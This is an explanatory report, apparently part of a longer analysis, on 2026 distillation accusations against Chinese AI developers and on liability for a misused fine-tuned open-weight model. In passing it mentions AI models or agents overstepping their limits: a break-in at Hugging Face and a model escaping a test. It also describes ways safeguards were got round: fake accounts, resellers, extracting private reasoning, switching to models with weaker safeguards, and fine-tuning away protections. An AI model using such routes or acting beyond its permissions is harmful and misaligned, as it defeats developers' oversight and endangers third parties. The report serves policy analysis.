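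In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a complaint to two US senators. It said that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). Piyush Sharma, who runs a security company, told CyberScoop that given this volume, "the goal was clearly replication". But the volume alone doesn't prove distillation. It averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a reseller with 25,000 ordinary customers could produce a similar total.

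Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, contains more detail and accuses seven developers.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
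| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No total |

DeepSeek's September figure is about 80 times its February figure, so naming the company doesn't seem to have deterred it. But Anthropic may also have become better at detecting DeepSeek's requests, and the totals don't show how much of the increase came from better detection.

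The September report also shows how easily an investigator could blame the wrong party. Alibaba used one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and moved to a second after Anthropic banned the first. Some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If Anthropic had attributed every request in a pool to the pool's biggest user, it would have blamed Alibaba for some of DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's requests.

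According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. One customer, whom Anthropic believes was probably connected to the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of a single person. An investigator who looked only at the request might have concluded that the Chinese military was using Claude, when the customer had chosen Kimi.

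Two other cases left fewer traces. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, so it needed no accounts of its own. Anthropic says MiniMax ran a reselling service through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. Anthropic points out that the service sold only American models and none of MiniMax's. That is weak evidence of who owned it, because any reseller might concentrate on models that Chinese customers can't buy directly. Anthropic presumably had better evidence but didn't publish any.

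### OpenAI and the American government

According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models. OpenAI said they had also got around its access restrictions by using third-party services that hid where the requests came from.

OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot in September 2026 was more cautious. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract its models' private reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that about 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious prompts on 24 and 25 July, and that there were 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation. OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, and said it was unclear whether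 the rest was related.

Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons". The method doesn't identify Moonshot either, because Anthropic found both Moonshot and DeepSeek using a very similar method against Claude, and outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August.

In a joint advisory on 8 September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) also accused Chinese companies of distillation. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and judged that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than acting on government orders. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI,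 CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

The government's and Anthropic's accounts differ on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports the agencies' claim that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5. Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot's activity at length without mentioning Fable, and the only developer it describes trying to distil Fable is Zhipu, which gave up. Outsiders can't tell whether the agencies had other sources or Anthropic left something out.

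### Alibaba as a suspect and a customer

In June 2026, OpenAI suspended access for users linked to Alibaba because it suspected distillation, and reported them to the American government, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. The article also describes a July *Financial Times* investigation in which OpenAI and Google confirmed that they sold AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military. The sales are legal because American restrictions cover mainland China but not Singapore, although the rules block direct access to a few leading models.

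OpenAI said that nationality alone shouldn't decide who gets access, and that it sells to Chinese-owned companies only where it can watch for misuse. Baidu declined to comment, and Alibaba and Tencent didn't respond. OpenAI hasn't published how many users it suspended or the evidence against them, and it isn't publicly known whether they worked for the Singapore subsidiary.

Tracing OpenAI accounts to Alibaba would not have proved anything improper, because Alibaba was allowed to be a customer. OpenAI would also have had to show what the users were doing with the answers. Anthropic bars Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries, so it can prove a violation by tracing an account to Alibaba. But the ban also gives Alibaba a reason to use false names, which makes the customer harder to identify than under OpenAI's policy.

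### Pangu and Qwen

Outsiders could examine the evidence in an earlier dispute over two Chinese models. On 30 June 2025, Huawei published the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model. Four days later, someone using the name HonestAGI claimed on the code-sharing site GitHub that Pangu showed an "extraordinary correlation" with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Anyone can build on Qwen, so the embarrassing part was the allegation that Huawei had presented the model as its own work.

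HonestAGI compared the models' attention parameters, the weights that control how much a model draws on each earlier part of a text. Zhang (2025) gives the correlation as 0.927. HonestAGI also pointed to a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. It said it had not built the model by continuing to train another company's, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab also said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. Reusing that code could explain the copyright notice, since a developer can reuse a program for running a model without copying the model's weights.

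It doesn't explain the correlation, but a correlation of 0.927 is good evidence of copying only if unrelated models usually score much lower. Anyone could check that using published weights, so the identity of the accuser, who was anonymous and claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, hardly matters.

The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy. The deletion doesn't show that the analysis was wrong, since the author may have had other reasons for removing it. No penalty is publicly known. Open files let outsiders test the claim, but didn't guarantee that they would agree.

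The same comparison wouldn't settle a distillation dispute, because a model trained on Claude's answers has its own weights, and a test for copied weights might not flag it. The model might behave like Claude, but so might one trained on Claude-written text from the internet. Testing a finished model also can't show who opened 25,000 accounts.

### Why outsiders can't check the logs

The accusers hold the records that would settle these accusations, and they have good reasons to keep them private. If they published the clues that linked accounts to a company, that company would learn which clues to hide next time. The logs also contain other people's private information, such as the names, email addresses and working passwords that Anthropic found in requests Chinese developers passed on to Claude.

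Several accusers are more convincing than one only if they reached their conclusions separately. Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that Moonshot was behind a campaign. Anthropic then announces evidence that is nine times as likely if Moonshot did it as if it didn't, which raises the outsider's estimate to 50%. Equally strong evidence that OpenAI found independently would raise it to 90%. But if OpenAI had only searched its logs for addresses that Anthropic had already linked to Moonshot, the estimate would stay close to 50%.

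Anthropic gives technical clues to other developers, and OpenAI has shared information about its July case with an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. This sharing helps developers block accounts, but it makes it harder for the public to know how many findings are independent. The NSA may have its own intelligence, or it may have relied largely on the companies' records.

The accusers also benefit if people believe them. Anthropic supports limits on chip sales to China, and its February statement argued that distillation strengthens the case for these limits. It also said that people wrongly take the rapid progress of Chinese developers as a sign that the limits don't work. In November, OpenAI called on Congress for a new law and tighter export controls. Both companies compete with cheap Chinese models.

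Governments also have interests in these accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that the White House warned about distillation in April, shortly before President Trump was due to travel to Beijing seeking economic concessions. TechRadar reports that the State Department also asked its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments, and that the Chinese embassy had denied the accusations. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the US campaign as preparation for further export controls and sanctions.

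An accusation can be true even when the accuser has an interest in the outcome, but that interest may lead a company to publish when it is 70% sure instead of 95%, or to describe a reseller's mixed traffic as the work of one rival. The accused company has an equally strong interest in denying the accusation. Its silence proves little, since an innocent company might also prefer not to open its training records to a competitor.

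### How a mistake would come to light

A person who loses an account by mistake can notice and complain. In 2026, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "cyber abuse", then apologised and restored the account after 11 days. During a wave of bans that November, other users said they had lost accounts they used only for themselves, including one who said they used the free version to read academic papers. OpenAI has said it bans whole networks of linked accounts, sometimes tens of thousands in a week. Even if only 1% of 20,000 bans were mistaken, 200 innocent people would lose their accounts.

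A wrongly named company has a harder task, because it would have to prove that none of its staff or contractors used the accounts, even though it doesn't know which accounts they were. A court could order the accuser to hand over its logs, or both sides could let an independent inspector see them in confidence. The inspector would also need records the accuser doesn't control, such as those of banks and cloud providers. In the Hugging Face case, two companies could identify the source with confidence because each had recorded the same logins.

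No American accuser is known to have withdrawn a distillation accusation, and nobody is known to have refuted one. But while the evidence stays private, a fifth of the accusations could be wrong without any known withdrawal or refutation.

### Known firms and unknown projects

Copying a competitor's model is a commercial wrong, and the accused were well-known companies. Investigators could compare the logs with the public profiles of the companies' staff and the release dates of their products. Whoever fine-tuned the water-plant model has no public profile, and a secret project that never uses an American company's model would leave nothing in that company's logs.

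Logs could still give early warning of a dangerous project that does rely on distillation. In an OpenAI experiment, models trained on a stronger model's full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than models trained only on its summaries and answers. Anthropic warns that a copy lacks the original's safeguards. Anthropic also says it caught Zhipu trying to copy American models' hacking capabilities before Zhipu released its GLM 5.3 model. Investigators therefore had a suspect and a likely purpose before there was a finished model to examine.

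The only known penalty in any of the distillation cases is loss of access. According to Anthropic, when Fable's safeguards hindered Zhipu's staff, they switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

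## Choosing whom to punish: base developer, fine-tuner, host or compute provider

Losing access to one model did little harm to Zhipu's staff, because they could switch to another. Anthropic could impose that penalty without going to court, but closing an account doesn't compensate anyone. Suppose a criminal gang downloads the water-plant model and uses it to contaminate a town's water, causing $100 million of harm. The gang deserves punishment most, but it operates from a country that won't extradite its members. The town's lawyers therefore turn to the parties that made the model available to the gang: the Canadian firm that trained the original, the fine-tuner, the American host, and the Malaysian compute provider with its reseller in Singapore.

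### Four tests of responsibility

The lawyers could ask who caused the harm, who could have prevented it most cheaply, who can be found, and who can pay. Causation matters mainly for fairness. The cost of prevention matters because a penalty makes people safer only if it can change what somebody does. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should usually place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. But even a party clearly to blame will pay nothing if investigators can't find it or it has no money.

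| Party | Did it cause the harm? | Could it have prevented the harm cheaply? | Can investigators find it? | Can it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | In part, by publishing weights that anyone could alter | Perhaps before publishing, but not afterwards | Yes, with a good provenance test | Usually, if it is a large company |
| Fine-tuner | Yes, perhaps on purpose | Yes, by not making or uploading the model | Often not | Rarely |
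| Host | Only by passing on the file | Yes, once somebody warns it | Yes, immediately | Usually, if it is a large site |
| Compute provider | Only by renting out chips | Only if it knew what the chips were doing | Only if invoices or logs lead to it | Usually |

The fine-tuner is the obvious choice on causation and prevention but the worst one on the other two tests. The host is easy to find and could have deleted the file in minutes, but only after learning that it was dangerous. The compute provider is harder to find than it seems, because nothing in the uploaded file shows which of the world's big data centres the fine-tuner used.

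### What a fine of $500 million is worth

A fine is large enough when the expected penalty equals the harm, because then people have a reason to go ahead only if they would gain more than everybody else would lose. If H is the harm and p is the chance of tracing the culprit, the fine has to be H/p. For harm of $100 million and a 20% chance of tracing the fine-tuner, the fine has to be $500 million.

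If the fine-tuner owns only $5 million, no court can collect more than that. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. The expected penalty is then 0.2 × $5 million, or $1 million, which is a hundredth of the harm. In the earlier example, the fine-tuner stood to gain $20 million from releasing the model, so a bigger fine would not change the decision to release it. Perfect attribution wouldn't either, because it would raise the expected penalty to only $5 million.

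The Canadian firm is easier to trace and has more assets at stake. Suppose a provenance test always identifies it, and publishing its weights has a 30% chance of leading to an attack like this one. For $4 million, the firm could remove enough dangerous material from its training data to lower that chance to 20%, which would prevent $10 million of harm on average. It has little financial reason to do this unless it is liable, in which case spending the $4 million would save it $10 million in damages on average. Liability would also mean that the town receives $100 million after an attack instead of $5 million at most.

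Now suppose the same filtering would lower the chance only to 29%. It would prevent $1 million of harm for $4 million, so even a liable firm would skip it, and liability would not make the model safer. The firm would still expect to pay $30 million in damages. If publishing the weights would bring in only $20 million of extra business, the firm would keep them private, even if the model were worth another $50 million to people who would have downloaded it. The public would avoid $30 million of harm but lose $70 million of benefits.

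Keeping the weights private is sometimes the right decision. If the model had been worth only $5 million to other people, the total benefit of $25 million would have been less than the expected harm. But a liable firm pays for all of the harm and receives only part of the benefit, so it will cancel some releases that were worth making.

### Holding the base developer responsible

The argument for blaming the Canadian firm is that it knew what would happen. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that anyone who has the weights can trivially switch off separate filters. Base developers seem to expect this too. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) takes their disclaimers of liability for other people's modifications as a sign that these modifications worry them. A developer that releases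 weights knowing this can't easily claim to be surprised when a modified model causes harm.

The base developer is also the only party that can act before the weights spread. Removing dangerous material from training data can help, because a model is harder to fine-tune for something it never learned about. Casper and colleagues describe one filtering method that needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Before release, the developer could also fine-tune the model maliciously to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, or give a limited group access and monitor how they use it.

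These precautions work best against dangerous biology, but the danger from the water-plant model is hacking. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can remove harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, such as attacking and defending computers. They also report that one attempt at filtering had no effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and write that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. The Canadian firm may therefore be closer to the example in which $4 million of filtering achieves almost nothing.

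If careful training can't prevent the harm, the firm can avoid liability only by not publishing. That would deprive researchers of models they can examine freely, and it would sometimes weaken defenders, such as Hugging Face when it needed an open-weight model to investigate its break-in. It also might not stop the attack. Suppose that in 80% of cases the fine-tuner would have started from somebody else's open-weight model instead. Keeping the Canadian weights private would then prevent only a fifth of the $30 million of expected harm, or $6 million. A release worth $25 million in total should therefore go ahead, but it shouldn't if there were no substitutes, because withholding it would then prevent the full $30 million.

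A Canadian or American court also has little power over a Chinese developer with no assets in either country. Liability could therefore move open-weight development abroad without reducing the number of dangerous derivatives.

The stronger version of this position would make the firm pay only if it had neglected a precaution that works. That would preserve the incentive to filter dangerous biology and test for tampering, without making the firm's liability for an open release depend solely on what strangers do with it. Its weakness is that judges would have to decide what a careful developer does when the research on filtering conflicts.

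### Holding the fine-tuner responsible

A fine-tuner who set out to build a tool for attacking water plants deserves far more blame than any other party. Punishing the fine-tuner does not burden the millions of people who fine-tune models harmlessly, and it does not hinder open-weight release. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* adds a practical reason: base developers are less likely to have any oversight of changes to an open model, and a fine-tuner who has the weights may be better equipped to find and reduce the risks of those changes than one who works through a developer's online service.

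A fine is nearly useless against someone with $5 million, but the deterrent effect of prison doesn't depend on wealth. Someone who would risk $5 million to gain $20 million might not accept a 20% chance of ten years in prison. Prison deters only people the police can reach, so the threat would mean little to an intelligence officer working under orders in their own country.

The fine-tuner may also have meant well, wanting only to build a maintenance assistant for water engineers. They might have $5 million, an account in their real name and no idea that anything was wrong. They would be much easier to find than a criminal who rented chips through a reseller, so a government that wanted convictions could end up punishing mainly careless amateurs. It could reduce this risk by reserving prison for people who intended harm or ignored clear warnings, and modestly fining those who uploaded a model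 without testing it.

### Using hosts and compute providers

Hosts and compute providers are businesses with addresses, bank accounts and customers they want to keep, so a government can find and penalize them without knowing who made a dangerous model. A host can also delete the model before anyone identifies its maker. A penalty that leads a compute provider to run know-your-customer checks makes later fine-tuners easier to identify, which makes threats to punish them more credible.

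Most of their customers are innocent, however, and liability for the harm itself would make providers turn many of them away. Suppose the fine-tuner rented 64 chips for a week at $2.50 an hour each, for a total of about $27,000, and $5,000 of that was profit. A provider liable for $100 million would expect to lose money on any customer with more than a one-in-20,000 chance of causing such harm. It would therefore turn away even a customer who was 99.9% likely to be harmless. Start-ups with no history and universities in unfamiliar countries would suffer most.

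Hosts would react similarly. On a site with two million models, a scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would flag about 20,000 of them. A host that had to pay $100 million for each dangerous model it missed would probably delete every flagged model, and perhaps stop accepting uploads from strangers. The uploads might then move to file-sharing networks, where no company can delete them. The leaked NovelAI and LLaMA files spread this way.

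Penalties that depend on their own conduct suit both businesses better. A host could be fined for leaving a model up for a week after a credible warning, and a reseller for never asking who its customer was. Such fines can work even if they are far below $100 million, because deleting a file or checking a company's owners costs little, and the government can easily prove that a business didn't do it.

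### Legal devices for an uncertain culprit

When several parties contribute to one harm, joint and several liability lets the victim collect all the damages from any one of them. That party then has to recover the others' shares. Suppose a court finds the Canadian firm 10% responsible, the reseller 20% and the fine-tuner 70%. The town could collect all $100 million from the firm. The firm could then demand $20 million from the reseller, but could get at most $5 million from the fine-tuner. If each party owed only its own share, the town would receive at most $35 million.

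Joint and several liability has one advantage in the water-plant case: victims can be compensated without finding the fine-tuner. But a court must first find the Canadian firm at fault, and a party with a small share of the blame may then pay nearly everything. Many American states have restricted joint and several liability because of this second problem. If the firm expects to be the only rich defendant, the rule will discourage open releases almost as much as full liability would.

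A different rule covers cases in which only one of the defendants did the damage. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't show who had fired it. The California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could prove the pellet wasn't his. The rule is fair because both had been careless and one of them had certainly caused the injury. If two resellers had each ignored warnings about their customers and one of them had supplied the fine-tuner, a court could treat them the same way. The rule would make no sense for the 40 account holders who downloaded the model's closest ancestor, since at least 39 of them may have done nothing careless.

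Market-share liability comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell attributed her malignant tumour to DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken while pregnant. About 200 companies had made DES, and Sindell couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proved it couldn't have made the pills her mother took. The makers used the same formula, so over many such cases each would pay for roughly the harm it had caused.

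Courts have divided liability for the drug DES among its manufacturers by market share, but derivatives of AI models are not interchangeable as DES pills were. One may help with homework and another may be used to attack water plants. An upload is also a single act, so payments would not balance out over thousands of similar cases. Dividing $100 million equally among Hugging Face's 13 million users would cost each about $8, too little to deter anyone.

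The device fits better when attackers used one of several similar open-weight models and investigators can't tell which. Even then, it would give developers a weak incentive to make their models safer. Suppose such attacks cause $100 million of harm a year, and a developer whose model accounts for 25% of downloads and 25% of the harm pays $25 million. If it makes its model half as harmful, total harm falls by $12.5 million to $87.5 million, but its bill falls by only a quarter of that, to about $21.9 million. A court could base the shares on how dangerous each model was instead of on downloads, but it would need reliable tests to measure that.

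Strict liability means that a party pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. It is useful only once investigators know whose model or computer was involved. Because nobody has to prove intent or carelessness, it suits accidents inside a developer's own systems. Hugging Face's losses in July 2026 are a good example. Intent was the difficulty with prosecuting OpenAI, but the companies' matching records left little doubt about whose models had caused the losses. A developer that pays for every escape from a test also has to consider whether to run the test at all, a judgment a court could hardly make for it.

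Collective sanctions punish a whole group for what one member did, in the hope that members will restrain each other. Suppose 40 accounts had downloaded the ancestor and a government fined each one $5 million. If the fine-tuner was one of them, its expected penalty would rise from $1 million to $5 million, still below its $20 million gain. The 39 innocent account holders would lose $195 million between them. They couldn't have stopped the fine-tuner, because they didn't know each other or what anyone else was doing.

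A group is a better target for punishment if it can monitor its members. A company, for example, might be barred from borrowing more models because the copy marked as its own leaked. Some governments may also be able to monitor developers on their territory. It would be much less reasonable to punish a country because a foreigner rented chips there through a reseller.

### When a thief releases the model

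If the Canadian firm had kept its weights private and somebody had stolen them, the firm would not have chosen to release anything. Courts are often reluctant to blame a theft victim for what the thief does next. In the United States, for example, someone who leaves the keys in a car is usually not liable if a thief steals it and runs somebody over, unless the circumstances made that especially likely.

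The case for liability is stronger with AI weights. Thieves have already reached weights at Fireworks AI, so theft is foreseeable, and only the developer and its contractors can guard the files. Suppose a theft would cause $1 billion of harm, and $30 million of better security would cut the chance of one from 5% to 1%. The security is worth buying because it would prevent $40 million of harm on average. But if the developer itself would lose only $200 million in business from a theft, the security would save it only $8 million on average, and the developer would not buy it unless it also had to pay for harm to others.

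Holding developers liable for stolen weights also avoids the strongest objection to holding them liable for open release, which is that thousands of people benefit from published weights. Hardly anyone benefits from poor security. Strict liability could still make a developer pay for a theft by a foreign intelligence agency that no company could have kept out. A negligence rule would avoid this, but a judge would then have to compare the developer's secret security arrangements with a standard that barely exists.

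Whichever rule a government chooses, it should not treat theft much more leniently than release, or a developer could escape responsibility by staging a break-in. The government also needs to learn about real thefts, which developers have a reason to hide if they are liable for them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that recent state laws require actual harm, such as death or injury, in their definitions of a critical safety incident, while a federal draft does not. Under a definition that requires harm, a developer could have its weights stolen in March and have no duty to report the theft as a critical safety incident until the thief's model hurt someone in June.

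The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the largest AI models, would have closed this gap by counting any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as an incident. The European Commission says that serious cybersecurity breaches of a leading model count as serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

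A developer may also store its weights on another company's machines, as the customers of Fireworks did. They could not have fixed their provider's security, so the provider was the party that could have prevented the theft at the least expense. Cloud contracts commonly limit a provider's liability to roughly what the customer has paid it. The provider could then lose a model capable of enormous harm to thieves and owe only a few months' fees, unless the law also let outside victims sue it directly.

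### The law in December 2026

Existing rules on advanced AI mostly apply to base developers, and they mostly punish failures to publish, report or check something. Ordinary negligence law still applies to everyone, but the water-plant town would have few precedents to rely on.

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Parties it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Base developers, and fine-tuners who use more than a third of the original training compute |
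| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developers of similarly large models |
| US rule on remote access to chips | In force since 19 November 2026 | Chip suppliers and data centres serving companies from China and other listed places |
| US federal bills on AI liability | Not law | Mainly developers, and in some bills also operators or deployers |

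Under the EU's AI Act, a fine-tuner takes on a model provider's duties only when the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* calls exceptional circumstances. Even then, the fine-tuner mainly has to document the modification. If the Canadian firm had trained the original model with 10²⁵ operations, 64 H100 chips would need about four years to exceed that threshold, and the fine-tuner used them for a week.

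If a fine-tuner can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is, according to Freshfields, a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the law classes as a systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The water-plant fine-tuning would reach about half of the lower threshold.

Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* warns that a less advanced model could pose unacceptable risks after someone significantly enhances it. A short training run on attack code can do more harm than a much longer run on harmless text. The compute threshold does spare the many people who fine-tune models harmlessly the paperwork, which seems to have been its purpose.

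The Canadian firm faces more legal risk in Europe. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that both the modifier and the original provider may have to comply. If another company builds the model into a system for the EU market, the firm keeps its duties unless it has expressly excluded that market, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

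These are duties to regulators and do not compensate victims. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents. Some of these incidents happened during testing, before any product was on sale. A broader Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can make someone who substantially modifies a product liable as if they had manufactured it. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which might protect a hobbyist who gives a model away.

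California's law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty for one violation is 1% of the harm in the water-plant case, and it would punish the developer for failing to plan or report, not for the attack. The law doesn't apply to a fine-tuner who adds a week of training to another developer's model. A separate California law covers fine-tuners because it prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. To benefit from it, a victim must be able to find the fine-tuner.

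New York's RAISE Act defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended act closely follows California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the act now uses revenue instead of computing power to identify the large developers that have extra duties. A secret laboratory with huge computing power and no sales could therefore avoid those duties. The state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

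Congress has not passed a liability law for advanced AI. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). By early December, a White House group had given leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

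In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three bills that would let the government block dangerous models and judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest. The Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also include civil penalties and leave states free to pass stricter laws, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

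The liability proposals seem designed for agents like OpenAI's. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The SAFE AI Act's rule on unintended actions would fit the break-in at Hugging Face well but the water-plant attack badly, because the gang intended what the model did.

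An older proposal, the AI LEAD Act, comes closest to choosing between several parties. A developer would be liable for harm if it failed to take reasonable care in designing its system, and a deployer (a business that uses the system) could be liable for modifying it without permission. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that a deployer could ask to leave the case if the developer was available, solvent and within the court's jurisdiction, unless the deployer was independently liable. The victim would therefore have a defendant who could be found and could pay, but an innocent deployer could be kept in the case because the developer had gone bankrupt.

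None of these bills deals mainly with hosts. Section 230 of the Communications Act broadly protects American websites from liability for what other people post, though it is unclear whether a court would treat model weights the same way. Senator Marsha Blackburn has drafted a bill that would repeal the section after two years, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. In the EU, a host is generally protected until it learns of illegal content, and must then remove the content quickly to stay protected. This is close to the approach that would suit hosts best, which is to penalize them for ignoring a warning.

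Compute providers and chip sellers face the harshest penalties of the four, but for breaking export rules, not for what their customers make. American law allows a civil fine of $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. A future rental as large as the $1.2 billion one through Tokyo could bring a fine of $2.4 billion if it needed a licence and had none. Because the fine depends on the size of the deal, it could ruin a reseller even if the customer had trained only a harmless translation model.

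The central question in these cases is often what the actor knew. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that he had not known of any diversion of Nvidia chips to China through Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Representative Brian Mast accused him of "very willful blindness". Export regulations count deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge, so a reseller can't protect itself by refusing to ask who its customer is.
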